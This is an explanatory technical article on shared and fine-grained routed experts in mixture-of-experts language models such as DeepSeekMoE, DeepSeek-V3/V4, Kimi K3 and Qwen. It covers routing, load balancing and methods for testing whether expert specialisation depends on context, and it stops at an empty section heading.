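# Shared experts, small routed experts and the context-dependence of specialisation in mixture-of-experts models

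## How a layer with shared and small routed experts works

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a transformer in which many layers contain several feed-forward networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token (a word or piece of a word). The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

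Many current models follow a design that Dai, Deng and colleagues set out in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024). Each layer has one or a few shared experts, which run on every token, and many small routed experts, from which a learned router picks a few. *DeepSeekMoE* claims that the shared experts absorb common knowledge and so leave each routed expert free to specialise. It is unclear whether the design gives each routed expert a fixed function of its own. It may instead move the processing that varies with context into the shared experts.

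### Where context enters the layer

A transformer carries one vector per token, the token's hidden state, through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies self-attention, which adds to a token's vector a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it. Then a feed-forward network (FFN) transforms each vector separately. Leaving out normalisation steps, a layer computes

$$\mathbf{u}_t = \mathbf{h}_t + \text{Attention}(\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_t), \qquad \mathbf{h}'_t = \mathbf{u}_t + \text{FFN}(\mathbf{u}_t),$$

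where $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the vector that token $t$ brings into the layer, $\mathbf{u}_t$ is its hidden state after attention, and $\mathbf{h}'_t$ is the vector that goes on to the next layer.

Attention takes the vectors of every token up to $t$, while the FFN takes only the vector of $t$. When the FFN processes "bank" in "the river bank", its only input is the vector for "bank", so it can use information about rivers only if attention has already added it to that vector.

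Experts are FFNs, so they work under the same restriction, as does the router. If an MoE layer treats "bank" differently in a text about rivers and a text about loans, it may be picking different experts or getting different outputs from the same ones. Either way, the difference comes from a difference in $\mathbf{u}_t$ that attention introduced in this layer or an earlier one. In the original design, the shared and routed experts read the same vector, so the architecture does not assign contextual processing to either group, and any division of labour between them comes from training.

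An FFN expands its input to an intermediate width, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and projects the result back to the original size. Its output is the sum of one vector from each intermediate entry. Cutting an FFN into four narrower ones and adding their outputs therefore gives exactly the same function, and the split makes a difference only when a router can choose the pieces separately.

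### The router, the gate weights and the balance loss

A conventional MoE layer has $N$ experts, each the size of a standard FFN. The router stores one learned vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ per expert and scores the experts by

$$s_{i,t} = \text{Softmax}_i\left(\mathbf{u}_t^{\top}\mathbf{e}_i\right).$$

The softmax function turns the $N$ dot products into positive scores that add up to one. The layer keeps the $K$ highest scores, sets the others to zero, and runs only the experts whose scores it kept. It multiplies each expert's output by that expert's score, called the gate weight $g_{i,t}$, and adds the result to the hidden state. Google's Switch Transformer used $K=1$ and its GShard used $K=2$. Layers of 8 or 16 experts were common when Dai and colleagues wrote their paper.

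The router learns which experts suit which tokens through the gate weights, without labels. If a larger contribution from a selected expert would have improved the prediction, training raises that expert's score for similar hidden states. An expert that the router did not select is not trained on that token. This makes the process prone to routing collapse, in which a few experts receive more tokens early in training, improve because of it, and are then selected even more often, while the others stay undertrained.

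The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty during training. Dai and colleagues use

$$\text{penalty} = \alpha_1 \sum_i f_i P_i, \qquad f_i = \frac{n_i}{T K' / N'},$$

where $N'$ is the number of routed experts, $K'$ is the number active per token, $n_i$ is the number of tokens, out of $T$, on which expert $i$ runs, and $\alpha_1$ is a small constant that sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity $f_i$ equals 1 when expert $i$ receives exactly its even share of tokens and 2 when it receives double. $P_i$ is the expert's average score. Since $f_i$ is a count, it passes no gradient, and training can reduce the penalty only by lowering scores, most strongly for the experts with the most traffic.

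Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) point out in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* that the formula can miss imbalance, because if the average scores are equal, the penalty is the same however lopsided the actual selections are. The penalty also puts pressure on an expert that would ideally serve one rare subject to take other tokens as well. Dai and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made their 16-billion-parameter model worse, so they set $\alpha_1$ to 0.001 for that model, compared with 0.01 for their 2-billion-parameter test model.

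DeepSeek later moved most of the balancing out of the loss, using a method from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Each expert gets a bias that the layer adds to its score when choosing the top $K$. After every training step, the method lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. In a test with softmax gates, this cut the busiest expert's excess load, as a fraction of an even share, from 0.937 to 0.027. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) barely changed, from 9.604 to 9.599.

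The bias affects which experts run, so a DeepSeek-V3 expert can run on a token without being among the best matches for it. The bias doesn't affect the gate weight, which still comes from the unbiased score. DeepSeek-V3 also has a very weak penalty (coefficient 0.0001) on imbalance within a single text, but otherwise balances load over a whole batch. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* argues that balancing over a batch gives experts more freedom to specialise by domain, since a text about one subject need not spread its tokens over all of them.

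### Splitting the experts, then keeping some of them on

The DeepSeekMoE layer makes two changes to a conventional layer, which has $N$ experts and runs $K$ of them for each token. The first change splits each expert into $m$ narrower ones, each with $1/m$ of the original intermediate width, and runs $mK$ of the resulting $mN$ experts. The total number of expert parameters stays the same, and so does the computation per token, apart from a slightly larger router. If the router always picked all $m$ pieces of an old expert together, with equal gate weights, the layer would behave like the old one, but the router can also combine pieces of different experts. Granularity is the usual word for how finely a designer divides the expert parameters in this way.

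Now take $K_s$ of the $mN$ small experts out of the router's hands and run them on every token. To keep the computation constant, the router picks $K_s$ fewer of the rest. The complete layer is

$$\mathbf{h}'_t = \sum_{i=1}^{K_s} E_i(\mathbf{u}_t) + \sum_{i=K_s+1}^{mN} g_{i,t}\,E_i(\mathbf{u}_t) + \mathbf{u}_t, \tag{9}$$

$$g_{i,t} = \begin{cases} s_{i,t} & \text{if } i \text{ is among the } mK-K_s \text{ routed experts with the highest scores,} \\ 0 & \text{if not,} \end{cases} \tag{10}$$

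$$s_{i,t} = \text{Softmax}_i(\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{e}_i). \tag{11}$$

$E_i$ is the $i$-th small expert, the softmax runs over the routed experts only, and the equation numbers are those of the original paper. That paper prints the lower limit of the second sum in (9) as $K+1$, a misprint for $K_s+1$; Wang and Kantarcioglu give the corrected form. The first sum covers the shared experts and the second covers the routed experts, all but $mK-K_s$ of which have a gate weight of zero. The last term is the hidden state, which passes through unchanged.

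Take $N=16$, $K=2$, $m=4$ and $K_s=1$, the configuration of the 2-billion-parameter test model. Splitting turns 16 experts into 64, each a quarter of the standard size, with 8 active. Making one of them shared leaves 63 routed experts, and the router picks 7. Before the split, the router could choose among

$$\binom{16}{2} = 120$$

selections for each token. After it, the number is

$$\binom{64}{8} = 4{,}426{,}165{,}368.$$

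Dai and colleagues give both figures as evidence of flexibility. They do not give the figure for the complete layer, which is lower, because one of the eight active experts is no longer a choice:

$$\binom{63}{7} = 553{,}270{,}671.$$

That is exactly one eighth of the previous number. A second shared expert would divide it by nine, to about 61 million. Splitting experts therefore raises this number and sharing them lowers it, but splitting has a far larger effect.

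These counts are upper limits. A trained router may use far fewer selections, and the counts don't show what any expert does. In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) recorded the routing of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B while it wrote hundreds of versions of a sorting function. Across 244,216 token positions in layer 14, 38.8% of possible expert pairs never ran on the same token. One expert ran on 67% of the positions and another never ran at all. A single programming task is a narrow sample, and many of the missing pairs would surely appear with more varied text.

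The total width of a layer's shared experts matters more than their number. Shared experts always run, and an FFN's output is a sum over its intermediate entries, so two shared experts of equal width are equivalent to one of twice the width. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering paper on running the model Kimi K3 efficiently, joins the model's two shared experts, each 3,072 entries wide, into one network of 6,144. Dai and colleagues use the same identity to build a dense comparison model, with no routing, out of sixteen full-size shared experts.

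The idea of an always-active expert predates DeepSeekMoE. Dai and colleagues credit the prototype to DeepSpeed-MoE (Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2022). They say the earlier work adopted it for engineering reasons, whereas they wanted to reduce redundancy, the duplication of the same knowledge in several experts.

### How much weight the routed experts carry

Equation (9) adds the shared experts' output without a gate weight, but multiplies each selected routed expert's output by one. These gate weights add up to less than one because the softmax distributes a total of one over all 63 routed experts, and the layer keeps only the seven largest values without rescaling them. Their sum depends on how the router distributes probability. If it gave every expert 1/63, the seven gate weights would add up to one ninth. If it put nearly all of the probability on seven experts, the sum would be close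 to one.

Later models changed this. DeepSeek-V2 still computed its scores with a softmax, as *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) notes in a statistical comparison of the two kinds of gate. DeepSeek-V3 scores each expert with a sigmoid, which gives a number between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the other experts' scores, and then divides by the sum over the selected experts:

$$g_{i,t} = \frac{g'_{i,t}}{\sum_{j} g'_{j,t}}, \qquad g'_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \text{Sigmoid}(\mathbf{u}_t^{\top}\mathbf{e}_i), & \text{if the router selects expert } i, \\ 0, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

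DeepSeek-V3 divides the scores of its eight active routed experts by their sum, so their gate weights always add up to one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the sigmoid with another positive function, the square root of a softplus. It takes all settings it does not specify from V3, presumably including this division. Kimi K3 also normalises the sigmoid scores of the selected experts, and its layer can then multiply the routed part by a constant.

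The reason for such a factor is that normalised gate weights still leave the routed experts quiet. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) works this out. Suppose that every expert's output has a variance of one and that the outputs are unrelated to each other. Then the shared part has variance $N_{\text{shared}}$, the routed part has variance $\sum_j g_j^2$, and the factor that makes them equal is

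$$M \approx \sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{shared}}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j g_j^2\right]}}.$$

A numerical simulation put $M$ at about 2.0 for one shared expert and four active routed ones. Equal gate weights give the same value, because the squares of four weights of 1/4 sum to 1/4, so the routed part must be multiplied by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ to match the variance of the shared expert. With eight equal gate weights that sum to one, and without $M$, the routed part would have an eighth of the variance of a single shared expert. The paper argues that the optimiser neglects the routed experts without this factor, and calls it crucial for stable training.

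The assumption of equal variance is reasonable for a fresh network but much weaker for a trained one, since a routed expert can learn to produce larger outputs that make up for a small gate weight. Gate weights alone therefore don't show how a layer divides its work. This requires comparing the output vectors after multiplying by the gate weights, or removing a component and measuring how much performance drops. The convention does give the shared experts a larger contribution at the start of training, but the size of this advantage differs between the original DeepSeekMoE and its successors, so a result about one may not hold for the others.

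### Which models use shared experts

Designers have not settled on whether to use shared experts. DeepSeek has kept at least one in every generation listed below, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has two. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has none, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026). Alibaba returned to using one in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

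| Model | Shared experts | Routed experts | Routed experts active per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 2 | 64 | 6 | Dai and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 256 | 8 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1 | 256 | 6 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 384 | 6 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 896 | 16 | *GC-MoE K3* |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1 | 256 | 8 | Hayashi and colleagues |
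| Qwen3-235B-A22B | none | 128 | 8 | Li |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and OLMoE, an open research model from the Allen Institute for AI, are also usually counted among the designs without a shared expert. Li lists gpt-oss-120b as having 128 experts, with 4 active. As Li remarks, small experts do not require shared ones. DeepSeekMoE introduced the two ideas together, but a designer can adopt either alone, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot separate their effects.

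Two of the models in the table also depart from equation (9) in ways that affect how a routed expert can use context. In Kimi K3, the router and the shared experts receive the full hidden state, a vector of 7,168 numbers, while the routed experts receive a projection of it with half as many. Only the shared experts can process any contextual detail that the projection discards.

DeepSeek-V4 instead changes how experts are selected in its first three MoE layers. A fixed hash function assigns them by token identity, without using the hidden state, so "bank" goes to the same experts in every text. If the routed output in those layers still varies with the context, the variation must arise after the selection.

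## What it means for specialisation to be intrinsic or context-dependent

Dai and colleagues define specialisation as each expert acquiring "non-overlapping and focused knowledge", meaning that each expert should hold one kind of knowledge that no other expert holds. The definition doesn't mention context. Later papers do, but they use the word for different things. In 2024 the developers of OpenMoE, an early open MoE model, reported "context-independent" specialisation. According to *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024), they based this on two observations: tokens go to only a few fixed experts, and neighbouring positions prefer similar experts. Both observations are about which experts run. Neither supports the separate claim that each expert does the same job in every text, though "context-independent" could easily be read that way.

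The question of whether specialisation is intrinsic or context-dependent combines three questions. The first, about selection, is whether the router picks different experts for the same token when the surrounding text changes. The second, about function, is whether a selected expert does one job or several. The third, about placement, is which part of the layer is responsible when a change of context alters what the layer adds to the hidden state.

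### Selection, function and placement

Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the hidden state of a token $v$ after attention in a context $c$, and let $S$ be the set of routed experts that the router selects for it. In another context $c'$, the same token has the hidden state $\mathbf{u}'$ and the set $S'$. Selection is context-dependent for this token if $S \neq S'$ for some pair of contexts. Almost any learned router will meet that condition for some token, so it is more useful to measure how much the sets differ on average.

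An expert's function, meaning the job it does, is harder to define. Its weights stay fixed after training, so $E_i$ is the same mathematical function in every text. An expert therefore does different jobs in different contexts only if no single description covers what it contributes across all the hidden states for which the router picks it. Different outputs are not enough, since a pocket calculator gives different outputs for different sums and still does one job. An expert does two jobs if, for example, one group of its intermediate entries responds to chemistry and another responds to cricket scores.

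An expert's specialisation is intrinsic if one description fits every context in which the router picks that expert. Whether an expert meets this test depends on how coarse the descriptions may be. "Processes text" fits every expert, but it is uninformative. A description is informative only if someone could use it to predict both what the expert will do and what it won't.

Placement can be written as an identity. Let $H(\mathbf{u})$ be the summed output of the shared experts, and $g_i$ and $g'_i$ the gate weights in the two contexts. The change in what the layer adds to the hidden state is

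$$\Delta = \underbrace{H(\mathbf{u}') - H(\mathbf{u})}_{\text{shared experts}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S \cap S'} \left[ g'_i E_i(\mathbf{u}') - g_i E_i(\mathbf{u}) \right]}_{\text{experts picked both times}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S' \setminus S} g'_i E_i(\mathbf{u}') - \sum_{i \in S \setminus S'} g_i E_i(\mathbf{u})}_{\text{experts swapped}}.$$

Suppose for simplicity that each expert's output is a single number. For "bank" in a text about rivers, the shared expert contributes 3, routed expert A contributes 1 and routed expert B contributes 2, for a total of 6. In a text about loans, the shared expert contributes 5, A contributes 1.5, and the router replaces B with C, which contributes −1, for a total of 5.5. The shared expert accounts for a change of +2, A for +0.5, and the swap from B to C for −3. The layer's output changes by only −0.5 because the large changes from the shared expert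 and the swap mostly cancel out.

The last term of the identity mixes two effects, because the incoming experts have different weights from the outgoing ones and also receive a different hidden state. It is therefore partly a matter of convention how much of the change we attribute to the router's choice.

### Cases in which the answers differ

A router might select an expert for a colon only when the colon separates hours from minutes. The expert would run on the colon in "the train leaves at 10:45" but not on the one in "Ingredients: flour, eggs". Whenever it ran, it would raise the probability of a two-digit number below 60. Its selection for the colon would be strongly context-dependent, but its function would be intrinsic, because one sentence describes everything it does. Attention and the router have already used the context by the time the expert runs.

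In the hash-routed layers of *DeepSeek-V4*, whose method comes from *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021), a given token always goes to the same experts. An expert in these layers can still treat "bank" differently in texts about rivers and about loans, because it receives the hidden state. Someone studying only which experts are selected might nevertheless call the layers context-independent.

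A shared expert runs on every token, so there is no selection to depend on context. Its output can still vary with context as much as any other expert's, because it receives the same hidden state as the router. The stated purpose of shared experts, to capture "common knowledge across varying contexts", may wrongly suggest that their output is context-free. In principle, the shared experts could do nearly all of a layer's contextual processing, while each routed expert added almost the same vector whenever it ran on a given token.

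Selection can also depend on context without affecting the layer's output. If experts 3 and 40 hold the same knowledge, a router can switch between them from one text to the next and the output stays the same.

If DeepSeekMoE works as its designers intend, many routed experts should resemble the colon expert. The rival account is that routed experts mostly supply something tied to the token, which the shared experts adapt to the text. Either account could be true whether or not the set of experts chosen for a token varies with context. Most of the published evidence is still about these sets, probably because they are by far the easiest thing to record.

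### What the overlap of expert sets measures

The usual measure of selection is the Jaccard similarity between the experts that a router picks for the same token in two contexts:

$$J = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}.$$

$J$ ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. If the router picks eight experts each time and four of them are the same, the union has twelve members, so $J = 4/12 \approx 0.33$ even though half of the experts stayed the same.

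*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) fed a model the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank". It found a Jaccard similarity of 14.3% between the two sets of experts in the first layer it compared, and described the routes as diverging by 86%. If the sets are the same size, a similarity of 14.3% means that they share a quarter of their experts. One pair of phrases can't establish the paper's conclusion that routing is semantic, because the phrases differ in every other word as well as in the sense of "bank". The paper also needed to measure the overlap between two different phrases about rivers for comparison. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* is better designed in this respect, because it uses pairs of texts that people had rated for similarity and compares words in similar contexts with words in different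 ones.

An average over a whole corpus can also hide the effect of context. If 95% of the occurrences of "bank" are financial, the word's routing will look nearly constant even if every occurrence that means a river bank goes to different experts. Hayashi and colleagues make a similar objection to the OpenMoE analysis, which added up routing by token across a dataset without checking whether the same token goes to the same experts when its context changes.

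The Jaccard measure also ignores gate weights, so an expert with a weight of 0.4 counts the same as one with a weight of 0.01. A tiny change in the hidden state can swap the eighth-ranked expert with the ninth, which lowers the score but may hardly affect the output.

High overlap doesn't show that context is absent, either. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) note that the router is a linear map. If $P$ is the matrix of router vectors, the scores of two hidden states $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{u}'$ differ by $P(\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{u}')$. Similar hidden states must therefore get similar scores, but very different hidden states can too, if their difference lies in directions that $P$ maps to zero. In five pretrained models, they found that pairs of tokens with distant hidden states sometimes had similar scores and sometimes had very different ones.

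Kimi K3's router turns a vector of 7,168 numbers into 896 scores, so at least 6,272 independent directions in the input space have no effect on the scores. Contextual information in those directions can still reach an expert and change its output.

### Correcting for chance

Comparisons between designs need another precaution, which the selection counts of Dai and colleagues illustrate well. If routers picked at random, two selections would coincide with probability 1/120 in a coarse layer that runs 2 of 16 experts, and about 1 in 4.4 billion in a fine one that runs 8 of 64. But the expected fraction of experts in common is the same in both layers. Each expert in one selection has a chance of $K/N$ of appearing in the other, and

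$$\frac{2}{16} = \frac{8}{64} = 12.5\%.$$

Counting identical selections is also misleading when routers are not random. Suppose that when the context changes, each selected expert has a 0.9 probability of staying selected, independently of the others. The whole selection then stays the same with probability $0.9^2 = 81\%$ in the coarse layer and $0.9^8 = 43\%$ in the fine one. A researcher who counted identical selections would conclude that splitting the experts made routing much more sensitive to context, although each expert is as likely to stay selected as before.

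This affects the Jaccard similarity much less, but still biases it slightly. Its expected value under random selection is 0.086 for 2 of 16 experts and 0.071 for 8 of 64. The score rises more than proportionally with the shared fraction, so its average is slightly higher in a layer where that fraction varies more.

Shared experts can distort the comparison too. In the complete DeepSeekMoE layer with 63 routed experts, of which 7 run, the chance overlap among routed experts is 7/63, or 11.1%. If someone includes the shared expert in the sets, every pair of sets has one guaranteed match, and the figure doubles to

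$$\frac{1 + 7 \times \tfrac{7}{63}}{8} = 22.2\%.$$

Selection would look steadier purely because of how the researcher had counted. Hayashi and colleagues rightly leave the shared expert out.

A simple correction rescales the observed overlap $o$ by the overlap $e$ that chance would produce:

$$\frac{o - e}{1 - e}.$$

It gives 0 for chance overlap and 1 for identical sets. An observed shared fraction of 50% becomes 0.43 when $e$ is 12.5%.

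The value $e = K/N$ assumes that the router uses all experts equally often, which real routers don't. If the router picks expert $i$ on a fraction $q_i$ of tokens, two unrelated selections of $K$ experts share on average a fraction

$$e = \frac{1}{K} \sum_i q_i^2,$$

and this is never smaller than $K/N$. The difference can be large. The busiest expert in the recordings of Hayashi and colleagues, which ran on 67% of positions, alone contributes $0.67^2/8$, or 5.6%, to the expected shared fraction, while equal use of all 256 experts would give 3.1% in total. Their random baseline for the Jaccard similarity, 0.016, assumes equal use, so their comparisons with it ("40 times random") overstate how much of the overlap is specific to the token.

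An empirical baseline is safer. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) uses one for images, because some object classes use sets of experts that overlap broadly with those of many other classes. It measures the overlap between each pair of classes relative to the overlap those two classes typically have with the rest, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. The equivalent for text would compare the expert overlap for the same token in two contexts with the overlap for unrelated tokens in the same layer.

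### Counting an expert's jobs

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, approach function through the causes of selection. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a hidden state into a few active features out of many thousands, each ideally tied to one recognisable concept. For each expert they take the 20 features that best predict its selection, have a language model describe each feature in words, and sort the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. Then they count how many clusters the expert's 20 features occupy. An expert with one coherent subject should occupy one cluster. Twenty features scattered at random would occupy

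$$50\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right] \approx 16.6.$$

The averages for the two models they tested were about 11, much closer to the random figure than to one.

This count is much more informative about when an expert runs than about what it then does. Suppose the router picks an expert for colons in times and in Bible references such as "John 3:16". The features would fall into unrelated clusters, but the expert might do the same job in both cases, predicting a small number. Lasy and colleagues raise this possibility and leave open whether experts group tokens by similar content or by similar processing needs. The opposite error is also possible, because an expert with a single subject may perform several operations within it. The count also depends on the quality of the autoencoder and the number of clusters.

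Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, also look at experts' outputs, because a selected expert may still output a vector near zero. They measure an expert's activity by the length of its output after gating, $g_i \lVert E_i(\mathbf{u}) \rVert$. They also project the output onto the model's vocabulary to see which next words the expert promotes, and compare that distribution with the average for the layer. To rule out high scores caused by small samples, they add a simulated expert that draws the same number of tokens at random.

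A high score on this comparison shows that an expert promotes an unusual range of words, but not that it has a single function. An expert that promoted both digits in timetables and closing brackets in LaTeX would also score highly. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the projection onto the vocabulary is unreliable in early layers, so there they rely mainly on the tokens the expert receives.

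Their verbal labels for experts are limited in a different way, because a language model writes each label from the 20 text passages in which the expert's output was largest. A label may accurately describe the expert's strongest effects, but intrinsic specialisation is a claim about every context in which the expert runs. When Lasy and colleagues used the same method to predict when experts would be selected in the open model OLMoE, the descriptions of 19% of experts were so narrow that they scored zero. This test is harder than the original and slightly different, because an expert can run often but have a strong effect only occasionally. The original test was also easier to score well on by chance. A scorer that accepted every example would have reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.67 on the original test, which had ten positive and ten negative examples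 per expert, and 0.26 on Lasy and colleagues' test, where 15% of examples were positive.

Looking inside an expert is a more direct test of its function. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored every intermediate entry (neuron) of the routed experts in six models by the size of its contribution to the output. They did this separately for subjects such as mathematics, medicine and code, and took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each subject. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples on different subjects.

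Some of that gap must come from expert selection, because a neuron scores zero when its expert doesn't run. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap they would expect between two samples of the same subject if each expert supplied the same number of top neurons as before, but those neurons were chosen at random. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so each subject relies on particular neurons within an expert as well as on particular experts. The gap between subjects also largely persisted for types of token that all the subjects share, so the test comes close to comparing one token across several contexts. These results weaken the view of an expert as an indivisible unit with one function. But they are only suggestive evidence that an expert does several jobs, because different neurons can serve one job, as different circuits in a calculator serve addition.

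### Removing experts and measuring variation

All of the measures so far are observational. Ablation is an intervention in which a researcher removes an expert, or sets its output to zero, and records how much the model's predictions worsen. *Beyond Parameter Count* (Chung, Malik and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of specialisation on ablation. Experts are specialised to an input if a small subset of them, which may differ between inputs, is enough for the model to get that input right.

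They tested this on handwritten digits with Soft MoE, a variant in which every expert receives a weighted mixture of all the tokens. They held the total number of expert parameters constant, kept a quarter of the experts and searched for the best subset for each image. Some subset gave the right answer for 94.69% of images with 4 experts, 99.90% with 8 and 100% with 16. Random subsets were right 46.57%, 51.95% and 58.94% of the time.

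The first set of figures looks like strong evidence that finer experts specialise more, but the number of subsets to search also grows, from 4 to 28 to 1,820. If each of the four subsets in the smallest model were right 46.57% of the time independently of the others, at least one would be right for

$$1 - 0.5343^4 \approx 92\%$$

of images. With 28 subsets the figure would be practically 100%. The subsets are surely not independent, so this is only a rough yardstick. Even so, the search would have succeeded almost as often by luck, and the rise with the number of experts says little about specialisation. Random subsets also do better as experts become finer, which again makes raw comparisons between designs unsafe.

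In language models, the main difficulty with ablation is redundancy. If removing an expert does little harm, the expert may be useless, or another may hold the same knowledge and compensate for its absence. A large loss shows that the expert matters, but not what it does, unless the researcher also checks which predictions got worse and in which contexts. The result also depends on which other experts are active. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) tests whether a selected expert's advantage over the best-scoring expert that the router passed over changes when the experts picked before it are replaced with alternatives. (The paper calls those other experts the "context", which does not mean the surrounding text here.) A single ablation score per expert averages over all such combinations.

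Zeroing is a particularly imprecise test for shared experts because the later layers have never received a hidden state without their contribution. A large drop in performance could come from removing something constant that those layers rely on, even if the shared experts do no contextual processing. A more precise test would replace the shared experts' output for each token with that token's average output over many contexts. This would remove only the variation with context, so any remaining drop would come from what the shared experts do with context.

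The variance of an expert's output for a fixed token across contexts measures the size of that variation without an intervention, and extends the two-context identity above to many contexts. It applies equally to shared and routed experts, so it is the natural measure of placement. However, a large change in output may affect later layers less than a small one does. Variance also doesn't imply contextual processing, because even the output of an expert that only multiplied its input by a fixed matrix would vary with context, as its input does. Variance can locate the change within the layer, but an ablation is needed to find out whether the model's predictions depend on it.

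## DeepSeek's argument that the design sharpens specialisation, and its experiments

Dai and colleagues argued for the design in January 2024, starting from two faults they saw in conventional MoE layers, which have only 8 or 16 large experts. The first, knowledge hybridity, is that each expert receives tokens about many unrelated subjects and stores knowledge of all of them in the same weights, although a model can hardly use such different kinds of knowledge at once. The second, knowledge redundancy, is that several experts each learn a copy of the same knowledge, such as basic grammar, because tokens that go to different experts often need it.

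Dai and colleagues argue that splitting the experts should fix hybridity, because the model can store different kinds of knowledge in different small experts and combine only those that a token needs. Shared experts should fix redundancy, because the routed experts no longer need their own copies of common knowledge and can use the space for more distinctive knowledge. The two changes together should therefore produce specialisation, which they define as "non-overlapping and focused knowledge".

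### How well the remedies fit the faults

Splitting experts does not reduce the share of tokens that each one handles. In a layer that runs 2 of 16 experts, an expert with an even load runs on 12.5% of tokens. After the split, the layer runs 8 of 64, and the balance loss still pushes every expert towards 12.5%. An expert with that load can't specialise only in chemistry, because far fewer than 12.5% of tokens are about chemistry. It could still have a narrow function, but only one that is useful in texts on many subjects, such as completing numbers or closing brackets. At this ratio of active to total experts, splitting therefore leaves more room for specialisation by operation than by subject. DeepSeek-V3 runs 8 of 256 routed experts, an average load of 3.1%, so its experts can specialise in narrower subjects.

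The argument about redundancy is stronger, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that every token needs some piece of common knowledge and that one copy per token is enough. If each expert runs on a fraction $K/N$ of the tokens, then covering all of them takes at least

$$\frac{N}{K} = \frac{16}{2} = 8$$

copies. Splitting alone doesn't help, since $64/8$ is also 8. A shared expert needs only one copy because it runs on every token. One shared expert of a quarter of the standard size could therefore free the space of up to seven small experts out of 64, or 11% of the layer's expert parameters. The real saving would be smaller if attention already supplies some of the common knowledge, or if the routed experts never duplicated it so neatly.

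However, the argument does not imply that a shared expert will learn only common knowledge. Training adjusts it to reduce the prediction error on every token, so it will learn whatever helps, which may include processing a token differently depending on the surrounding text. Dai and colleagues explain what the routed experts no longer need to store, but they give no reason to expect that each routed expert will then do the same job in every context.

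### The 2-billion-parameter models

Dai and colleagues tested the design by training small models on the same 100 billion tokens, mostly English and Chinese, with the same settings. DeepSeekMoE had nine layers, each with 1 shared expert and 63 routed experts, 7 of which ran on each token. The main measure was loss on the Pile, a public collection of texts from many sources. Loss is the average negative log of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so lower is better.

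The table gives the size of each model's expert layers in units of one standard FFN. "GShard×1.5" is GShard with experts 1.5 times as large, and "Dense×16" runs sixteen standard FFNs on every token.

| Model | Total expert size | Active per token | Pile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 1 | 2.060 |
| Dense×4 | 4 | 4 | 1.908 |
| Switch Transformer | 16 | 1 | 1.881 |
| GShard | 16 | 2 | 1.867 |
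| GShard×1.2 | 19.2 | 2.4 | 1.824 |
| GShard×1.5 | 24 | 3 | 1.808 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 | 2 | 1.808 |
| Dense×16 | 16 | 16 | 1.806 |

A further baseline, which assigns experts by a fixed hash of the token, reached 1.932.

DeepSeekMoE's loss was 0.059 lower than GShard's with the same number of total and active parameters. This means it assigned about 6% more probability to the correct next token, as a geometric average. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to match it. Dai and colleagues regard Dense×16 as the upper bound for an MoE model of this size because it always runs all of its expert parameters. DeepSeekMoE's loss was within 0.002 of Dense×16's while running an eighth as many expert parameters.

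The pattern of the gains fits the claim about redundancy. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, GShard answered 10.2% of questions correctly and DeepSeekMoE 16.6%, a much larger relative gain than on most of the other benchmarks. GShard×1.5 reached 15.7%, so extra parameters help a lot on this test. DeepSeekMoE therefore behaves like a larger model, as it should if it wastes fewer parameters on duplicates. But any other improvement in how the model uses its parameters would have the same effect. DeepSeekMoE also differs from GShard in both the size of its experts and its use of a shared one, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

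The specialisation tests come from this small model, and the later comparisons at 16 and 145 billion parameters are mostly about benchmark performance. The test models are now mainly of historical interest. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens according to *DeepSeek-V4*, 330 times as many as it used for the test models.

### Separating the effect of splitting from that of sharing

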